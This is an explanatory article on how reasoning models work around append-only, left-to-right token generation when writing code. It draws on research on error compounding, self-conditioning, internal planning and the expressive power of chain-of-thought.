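# How reasoning models draft and revise code to work around left-to-right generation

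## How a language model writes code, and what a reasoning phase adds

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes a program as it writes any other text, in small pieces from left to right, and it cannot change a piece that is already part of the answer. Programmers, by contrast, sketch, return to earlier parts of the file, rename things and delete. Since 2024, AI developers have given their leading models a partial substitute for this freedom by having them write a long working text before they answer. In this text, these models, called reasoning models, can plan the program, draft it, check the draft and start again before writing the version that the user receives.

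### One token at a time

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and the choice of vocabulary affects how many it needs to represent a piece of code. OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, from GPT-3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding tokens for runs of whitespace of different lengths let Codex represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

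*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual formal account. A language model is a function that takes the tokens so far, called the prefix, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the prefix and calls the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

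p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

that is, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in view of everything before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. The technical name for writing in this way is autoregressive generation.

The equation itself doesn't restrict which programs a model can write, because it is the chain rule of probability and can express any distribution over programs, including a flawless programmer's. The restriction comes from the procedure, which fills each position once and never returns to it. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, call this the append-only constraint, meaning that whatever the model emits at step t stays at position t in the finished program. Attention lets the network consult earlier tokens but not change them. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026),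 a survey of other ways to generate code, gives the example of a closing brace on line 500 that has to match an opening brace on line 10. The model can look up line 10, but it can't correct a mistake there.

A model would therefore lose nothing by writing code in order if it always knew what the rest of the program would require. But it performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and within that it has to anticipate the needs of perhaps forty lines it has not written yet. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) faults token-by-token generation for lacking "a mechanism for global planning". The fairest reading of this criticism is probably that the model may well plan implicitly, but the procedure has no separate step for planning.

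### A function that starts wrong

Suppose a user wants a function that returns the k most frequent words in a text and skips any words the caller wants ignored. A model that answers directly might write this:

```python
def top_words(text, k):
    counts = Counter()
    for word in text.lower().split():
        if word not in ignored:
            counts[word] += 1
    return [word for word, n in counts.most_common(k)]
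```

The second line uses `Counter`, a class from Python's standard library that the file has not imported. The fourth line needs the ignored words, but the signature (the opening line, which names the function and its parameters) doesn't include them. By the time the model reaches `ignored`, both omissions are already in the prefix.

The missing import is easy to mend. Python looks up the name `Counter` only when the function runs, so `from collections import Counter` works even at the bottom of the file, provided nothing calls the function before that line. The signature has a remedy too, as long as the answer is still open. The model can write a second `def top_words(text, k, ignored):` further down, and Python will use the later definition. The file then carries a dead function above a live one, which is ugly but correct. (A C compiler would reject the duplicate.)

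Adding more text does not fix every mistake. If the answer ends after the six lines above, the user gets a function with the wrong signature, and any code that passes it three arguments stops with an error. A wrong choice of algorithm is even harder to correct. If the words arrive as a live stream and the counts should cover only the last hour, a counter that only adds has no record of when each word came in, and every function that reads from it would need replacing. The model could append a complete new program below the old one, but it would then be writing the program twice in the same answer.

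### A place for the first attempt

A reasoning model does its first writing somewhere else. In the reasoning phase it produces a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and afterwards the final answer, which is the program it hands over. With z for the trace,

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

and both factors again break down into single tokens from left to right. The model can no more alter a token in the trace than one in the answer. The difference is that the trace is not the program, so the identity that Yang and colleagues describe no longer covers everything the model writes. A draft, meaning a full or partial program inside the trace, can turn out to be wrong, and the model can write a different one beneath it. Replacing an earlier draft, plan or answer with a different one is revision. In the word-counting example, the model would run into `ignored` while drafting and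 could then open the final answer with the import and all three parameters in place. The failed draft stays in the prefix, where it can still influence what follows. The model supersedes it without erasing it.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes the reasoning phase similarly. Anthropic explains that without this phase, a model has no room to do scratch work or change its approach partway through, so its first attempt must be correct. The model generates the thinking text just as it generates the answer, but the thinking is kept separate.

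Language models were writing out intermediate steps before reasoning models existed. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write these steps into a "scratchpad", which greatly improved their long addition and their ability to work out what a given program does when it runs. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used no extra training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best result of the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. These chains of thought tended to follow one approach to the end, even when it was wrong. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then introduced o1, which the company says learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails. In January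 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 and let outsiders read its reasoning traces.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) annotated 400 of these open traces in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found a regular pattern. The model restates the problem, works through it in one long cycle to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in further, mostly shorter cycles, and settles on a final answer. The four annotated tasks covered mathematics, reading and safety, but not coding. Asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them insist on sitting together, DeepSeek-R1 found the correct answer of 720 early, then tried other approaches and got 240 and later 480. Reflection is reasoning that continues after a first candidate answer, whether or not it changes that answer, and this trace shows that the change can be for the worse.

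The reasoning phase is nearly compulsory in current models. OpenAI's developer guide describes a scale of reasoning effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the setting "none". A trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and customers pay for these as output tokens although they cannot see them. Developers cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 either, though a Claude model in adaptive mode may skip it for a simple request. Anthropic returns at most a summary of the trace, written by a different model. Outsiders studying drafts therefore have to rely largely on models with open traces, such as DeepSeek-R1.

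### Automatic checking, in training and in tests

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a machine can do the scoring. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using a compiler to check the model's programs for contest problems against predefined test cases, and simple rules to check final results in mathematics. In the version called R1-Zero, the only other reward was for format, chiefly for keeping the reasoning between designated markers. The score did not depend on what the reasoning trace contained, so a trace with five abandoned drafts scored as high as a direct one if the final program passed. The model could therefore develop whatever drafting habits led to passing programs.

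Researchers judge the finished models in a similar way. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test runs the function on a chosen input and checks the output). They popularised the measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it they drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

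1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n. That case, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a single submitted program solves, and it is the figure that matters most to someone who asks once and uses what comes back.

A model's score can be much higher at larger values of k. On one HumanEval problem, a program from Codex had a 0.005 probability of passing, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. These scores are long out of date, but the gap between them shows why a result means little without its k. For a reasoning model, pass@1 allows one submitted program, even if the reasoning trace contains ten drafts.

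The tests that decide the score are normally hidden from the model. A contest problem may come with a few public examples, which a model can use while it reasons, but a program that handles them may still fail a hidden test with an empty input or a very large one. Under the append-only constraint, a model that writes a function from scratch must commit to its parameters before writing the body. HumanEval's prompts supply the function signature, so a model cannot make the mistake in `top_words`. Scores on such problems are therefore weak evidence of how often models choose the wrong parameters.

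### Revision, parallel sampling and self-repair

Revision inside a trace is easy to confuse with two other ways of spending more computation on a problem.

In parallel sampling, the model answers the same request many times from the beginning, without access to its other attempts. The attempts differ because the software draws tokens at random. A selection step then chooses among them. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a specialised version of o1 generated 10,000 candidate programs per problem. The system grouped the candidates by their output on test inputs that the model had written, ranked them, and submitted 50. It scored 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. Submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362, just over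 the threshold for a gold medal, which shows that the selection step often missed correct programs among the candidates.

The later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and a much simpler selection rule. While reasoning about contest problems, o3 would write a slow, simple solution and compare its results with those of its fast one. The comparison between the models does not show how much of the improvement came from revision within a reasoning trace, because o3 also had much more training and its 50 submissions were still selected from 1,024 parallel samples.

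Self-repair begins after the answer is finished. The model receives its own program back, often with execution feedback (an error message or failed test from running the code), and writes a new version. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval and found that the first repair brought the largest gain for each, between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points, and that two rounds brought most of the total gain. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that for the models of that time, the gains were often modest, and sometimes absent, after accounting for the computation that repairs used. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts in small code models. Fresh attempts did better at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where just showing a model its own failed program lowered the pass rate by six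 to seven points. At 7 billion the difference was no longer significant, so the finding may not extend to large models.

When a model revises code inside a reasoning trace, it can see its failed attempt, as it can in self-repair. Figures from self-repair can't settle how this affects revision inside a trace, and measuring the effect directly is difficult. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which classifies reasoning inside a trace as "internal scaling", points out that it lacks clear intermediate checkpoints. A round of self-repair leaves two complete programs that anyone can test, while a trace may leave half a function, a sentence of doubt and a new plan.

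Tools make revision and self-repair even harder to tell apart, since o1 could already run code during its reasoning and Claude models can think between tool calls. A model can therefore get execution feedback during revision as well as during self-repair. The difference is that self-repair begins after the model has given the program as its answer.

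## How an early mistake affects everything written after it

The wrong signature in `top_words` spoils one short function. According to a well-known argument, long answers in general will almost certainly go wrong somewhere, even if the model is very good at each step, because every token stays in the prefix.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on a lecture slide headed "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" that the longer a model's answer is, the less likely it is to be correct. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 200-token answer about 13%. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun still sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end.

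The same arithmetic shows how long a task a model can finish. Let p = 1 − e be the probability of getting a step right, where a step can be a token, a line or a subtask. The probability that t steps in a row are all right is pᵗ. To find the number of steps H at which this falls to a chosen success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H, the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate, the horizon length. For a success rate of one half, H is about 69 steps when the accuracy per step, p, is 0.99, and about 693 when p is 0.999. At that success rate, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate when p is close to 1. LeCun takes the formula as a reason for pessimism, but Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% that looks negligible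 on a test of single steps makes the horizon ten times as long.

### Can later text repair an error?

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, regardless of what came before, and that no later step corrects an earlier error. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet these assumptions.

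Whether an error can be repaired depends partly on what counts as an error. If an error is a token after which no continuation can be correct, repair is impossible by definition, but such tokens are rarer than ordinary mistakes. The missing import in `top_words` isn't one. If an error is any mistake, errors are more common, but many can be repaired. The pessimistic conclusion requires errors to be both common and impossible to repair, and neither definition supports both.

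*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal version of the argument, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. For code, it suggests measuring how far a program is from a correct one by counting failed tests. But a file missing only an import can fail every test, then pass them all once its last line adds the import.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models partial programs that contained a likely bug, and pass rates typically fell. But models could sometimes work around the bug. In one case the researchers had changed `!=` to `==`, and CodeGen-2B-mono, a small code model, still completed a correct program by adding a `continue` statement.

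A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argued against LeCun that a model can reach a wrong answer in its written reasoning and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the constant error rate instead. It argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while syntax and context nearly determine the rest. With k key tokens among n,

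P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Concentrating the risk of error in a few tokens does not by itself make the whole text more likely to be correct. If ten key tokens out of 300 each have a 2% risk of error and the rest each have a 0.01% risk, the chance that all 300 are correct is just under 80%, almost the same as if every token carried the average risk. The formula predicts better odds than LeCun's only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This is plausible for a single function, which has one signature however long its body is, but less obvious for a large program, where each new part brings its own decisions.

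### When the context contains the model's own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, added its number to a running total and reported the new total, without any written reasoning. The model had the knowledge it needed in the dictionary and the plan in the sequence of words, so it only had to carry out the plan.

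The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each turn only on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so they did not count an earlier mistake again when it carried over into later totals.

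The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length alone has some effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its context, and a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

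Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) similarly finds that larger models do better on single steps, but their errors still compound over long puzzles. In those puzzles, isolating the steps from one another helped more than just shortening the context.

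*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a simple recurrence to show how such an effect could grow. If the failure rate is q when no earlier step has failed, and earlier failures raise it in proportion to a coefficient c, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches about 11% at step 50. These values are only illustrative, since the paper does not fit the recurrence to data.

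Self-conditioning can't make the first error happen sooner, because the context contains no errors before that point. If one wrong step ruins the task, as the horizon formula assumes, self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate. It matters when the model can recover from an error, for example by replacing a faulty draft.

With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the text in the most likely way. The software also removed the reasoning traces from earlier turns, which may have let the models approach each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps and kept them in the history still did worse as the errors increased. Prompting models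 to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

This result covers errors in earlier answers, but an abandoned draft is in the trace that the model is still writing. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested a situation closer to that. It placed a slightly altered version of a correct conclusion at the start of a reasoning model's trace, followed by the word "Alternatively". The model could have discarded this opening, but its final answers became substantially less accurate. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls a similar effect the "Prefix Dominance Trap". Poor openings severely constrained later reasoning, while openings from correct traces reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. Its tasks included mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, so the size of the effect for drafts of code is uncertain.

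### How many steps models manage

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. No model that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With reasoning, the longest lists were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, using the horizon formula with s = 0.8. These results are from 2025, and the leading models have changed since.

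The gain did not come simply from using more tokens. In Gemma3-12B, a majority vote among many direct answers, using as many tokens as written reasoning, improved results only marginally. A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are probably harder to shortcut. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

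*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) later tested a longer chain of dependent steps. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, which takes 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these (62%) were exactly right. If each step were 99% accurate, about 14% would be right. Another 71 runs with that provider never produced a fingerprint. Some were aborted development runs, but others looped or stopped early, so 62% overstates how reliably the model finishes the task.

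Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text into the ordinary message did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Qwen3 could still keep a running sum without its earlier reasoning, perhaps because every answer already showed the total. In the MD5 task, the model also had to track which round it was on, and in several long runs it skipped from round 39 to round 48. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model does not skip rounds when it writes out a counter. Earlier text can therefore help or harm later work, depending on whether it records the work so far correctly.

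### Does next-token training teach foresight?

The argument that small errors compound assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that for some tasks the model fails to learn this. In ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it, never from its own output.

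Bachmann and Nagarajan use the example of a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outwards from a central start node and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. Most of the path is easy to learn under teacher forcing, because the correct previous node is already in the prefix and only one connection leads outwards from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first node after the start, because choosing that node requires knowing which path reaches the goal. Once the model has learned the shortcut, training on the rest of the path no longer helps it learn to make that choice.

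Models trained on up to 200,000 such graphs were tested on new ones of the same shape. On graphs with d paths, they found the right one about 1/d of the time, which is no better than guessing. This was true of both transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and Mamba, an alternative. Even models trained from scratch could learn the task when they wrote the path backwards from the goal, since only one path leads back from there. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

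Code has a similar structure, although Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test code. In finished programs, a function's signature comes before its body and usually fits it. Training therefore gives a model much more practice at writing a body to fit an existing signature than at choosing a signature for a body that hasn't been written yet.

There are several replies to the critique. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained by next-token prediction on path-finding tasks held information about distant tokens before writing them, although on grammar tasks models held it only for the next few tokens. Training also no longer ends with next-token prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices. Bachmann and Nagarajan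 themselves observe that finding the first node requires a chain of thought that traces the path back from the goal. A reasoning model can write this chain in its trace before answering, which their models had no chance to do.

### Planning inside the network

Models can also prepare for later words without writing a plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. When they inserted patterns for other words in 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words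 in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

Work on open models suggests that such planning is uneven and usually short-range. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the largest models of three families and could read information about the coming rhyme from each model's internal state at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. In ordinary text, their predictions from the internal state were no better by eight tokens ahead than predictions from simple word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B prepares for "accountant" when it chooses "an" over "a", but rarely plans several tokens ahead.

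Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined 60 short Python tasks that the small model Gemma-2-2B could solve. They found planning in 13, word-by-word improvisation in 11 and no clear answer in the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires the argument `key=lambda x: x[1]`. Before writing the comma that introduces this argument, the model already had internal activity pointing to the `1`. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. Planning did not guarantee a correct program, since in another task a version of the model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) planned towards the wrong formula.

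### How tight the constraint is

Models can write long programs left to right more reliably than the compounding formula suggests. They can repair many mistakes by adding text, and the best reasoning models of 2025 could already carry out hundreds or thousands of simple steps. Left-to-right writing causes the most difficulty with early decisions that affect much later code, such as a function's parameters or the way a program stores its data. The planning that researchers have found inside models mostly covers a phrase or a line, while a function's signature may have to suit forty lines of code. The largest current models may plan further ahead, but the published experiments cover smaller or older ones. Writing a draft first helps, although a bad draft can make the next one worse.

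## What a draft that can be discarded makes possible

A draft in the reasoning trace helps in two largely separate ways. It lets the model work in a different order, for example by writing a function's body before settling the signature in the final answer. It also adds computation, because each token in the trace requires another pass through the network.

### The trace as a hidden variable

The user needs the answer y and not the trace z, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could have led to it:

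p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Statisticians call z a hidden or latent variable. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this sum from the probability the same model assigns to y when it answers without a trace. The two values can differ widely.

In the `top_words` example, only a signature with three parameters is right. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answering directly writes the right first line with probability 0.55 and, when it does, completes the body correctly 90% of the time. It then succeeds about half the time overall. Suppose also that when the model reasons first, 80% of its traces contain a working draft.

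| Before the answer | Share of traces | Right first line | Right body after that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with a working draft | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trace without one | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The probability that the first line is right is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.55, or about 0.90, and the whole program is right about 88% of the time. From x alone, the model has to predict what the body will need, but with a working draft in the prefix it only has to copy the draft's final signature. The draft's first line was no easier to choose, but a mistake there wastes only some tokens.

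*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the distribution of answers given questions may be hard to learn directly, while the distribution of reasoning given questions and that of answers given both are each easier to learn. In use, a model draws one reasoning trace and answers from it instead of summing over all possible traces, so a user who gets an unlucky trace gets the 50% odds in the table's last row.

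### Texts that are hard to write in order

The LessWrong post *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* gives a simple example of how much the order can matter. A model asked for two large random primes p and q followed by their product can choose the primes and multiply them. If it has to give the product first, it must write the digits of pq with nowhere to store p and q. A model that could do this reliably could also factor large numbers, because someone could start its answer with the number to be factored and let it continue. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient left-to-right model can do the task in that order. If the model has hidden tokens, it can work out p, q and their product there before writing the answer. The post mentions generating a Sudoku as a similar case, since it is easier to start with the solution and erase numbers.

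Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a more general result. They consider texts made of a logical formula followed by values that make it true, for example (A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), followed by 1101. Such a text is quick to check but hard to write from left to right, because the symbol after the formula may be a 1 only if some solution begins with 1. They show how to turn any formula into a second one that always has a solution, but has one beginning with 1 only if the original formula has a solution. A model with the right next-symbol probabilities could therefore be used to decide whether any given formula has a solution. This problem is NP-complete, and problems of this kind have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

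The theorem applies to every compact autoregressive model, meaning one whose parameters and computation grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. It assumes that compact models cannot solve NP-complete problems, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Under that assumption, no compact model, however much data it is trained on, can even give positive probability to exactly the valid texts, or come within a constant factor of the right next-symbol probabilities. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a related gap inside a model's own distribution, where each next-token probability can be easy to compute while finding the most probable complete text remains hard.

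Hidden text removes the limit that Lin and colleagues found. If the model can first write a string that the reader never sees, it can choose a solution and then write a formula to fit it. The hidden string must come before the visible text, because it adds no power once the model has already written every visible symbol. However, computing the probability of a given visible text now requires summing over exponentially many hidden strings.

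A reasoning model gets only part of this benefit because it writes its trace before the answer but after the request. It can start from the solution if the user asks for a puzzle, but it still has to search if the user supplies the formula. It can guess and check in its trace, but with 30 variables and a single solution, a blind guess succeeds about once in a billion tries. In code, a hidden draft therefore helps when a function's signature depends on its body, but it doesn't make a hard search problem easy.

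### Written steps as extra depth

The second benefit comes from the way a transformer computes. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, 28 in the open model Qwen-2.5-7B and 64 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Within a layer, the network can process many positions in parallel, but each layer has to finish before the next begins. A calculation whose steps each need the previous result can therefore run out of layers, unless there is a faster way to do it in parallel.

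Writing a result down gets around this, because the token goes back in at the bottom layer and the calculation can continue from there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that a model did no better than answering directly when it wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that this is because the dots take up as many tokens but carry no intermediate results.

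Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on several tasks. In one, the model had to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects, much like following a ball under shuffled cups. Models that answered directly were usually right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five. Models that wrote out the position after each rearrangement did well. Extra information during training could have explained the difference, so the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without writing them down and reading them back. This was enough for adding moderately long series of numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, but not for combining the rearrangements.

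### How many steps are needed

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured how the benefit depends on the growth in the number of written steps with input length n. For an input of 1,000 tokens, logarithmic growth means around ten steps, linear growth means some multiple of a thousand, and quadratic growth, which is one kind of polynomial growth, means around a million. The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer and has a tape it can rewrite.

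| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | At most what a computer can do with logarithmic memory | Nothing beyond circuits of constant depth |
| Linear | Any finite-state machine and any linear-time Turing machine, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time | Any circuit with a linear number of logic gates |
| Polynomial | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Any circuit with a polynomial number of gates |

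A few written steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem that would benefit from a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the length of the input. If the number grows quadratically, a transformer can decide whether a chain of one-way links leads from one node of a network to another. Transformers without written steps probably cannot solve this problem in general. Programmers face the same problem when they check whether one function can end up calling another.

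Both sets of results depend on idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal use a simplified form of attention, a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different network for each input length. The disadvantage of answering directly is also partly conjecture. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) place transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. Nobody has proved that this class is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The survey also lists a 2026 theorem that a transformer with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine if it can write unlimited steps.

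The proof that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine is relevant to drafting because the machine overwrites its tape, while the transformer can only append text. Each token records one change, including the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moved. To read a cell, the network adds up the moves to find the current position, looks for the latest token written at that position, and takes the symbol from it. Older values of the cell stay in the text, but the network ignores them. When the simulated machine stops, the transformer writes out the result one symbol at a time, using the same kind of lookup. A reasoning trace with several superseded drafts followed by a clean final answer has much the same form.

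Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) connect this line of work to the hidden-variable account in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They treat a language model as a distribution over texts and delete the working steps from its output. The resulting distributions are the same ones that probabilistic Turing machines (programs that can also toss coins) can produce.

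Written steps are inefficient for work that could run in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that a chain of thought can do such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. A model that feeds its internal states back without turning them into tokens needs only as many rounds as the calculation is deep, provided the network is large enough. Drawing tokens at random, however, lets a model approximate some distributions that the deterministic alternative cannot.

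### Which tasks gain from written steps

If depth is the bottleneck, written steps should help most on tasks with long chains of dependent operations. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three models with no built-in reasoning phase. Each model answered the same questions twice, first directly under a tight length limit, then with up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning. GSM8K is the set of math word problems that Wei and colleagues used.

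| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 74.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

Written steps added 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests of mostly factual knowledge. Within MATH, they helped more on deeper problems. Kurtulush used the number of equations in each problem as a rough measure of depth. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy when answering directly fell from 45.5% on the shallowest problems to 15.4% on the deepest, while its accuracy with written steps stayed between 82% and 89%. Memorised answers do not seem to explain the gain from written steps, because it was about as large on GSM8K problems with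 different names and numbers.

The results for code are harder to interpret. Written reasoning helped two models but lowered the smallest one's score by almost 29 points, which Kurtulush does not explain. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a function, so the experiment compared writing code immediately with explaining it first. Something else may have affected the direct scores, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's breakdown of HumanEval by how deeply the code is nested does not resolve this, because its direct-answer figures for the 32B model imply an overall score of about 16%, which is inconsistent with the 62.2% in the main results.

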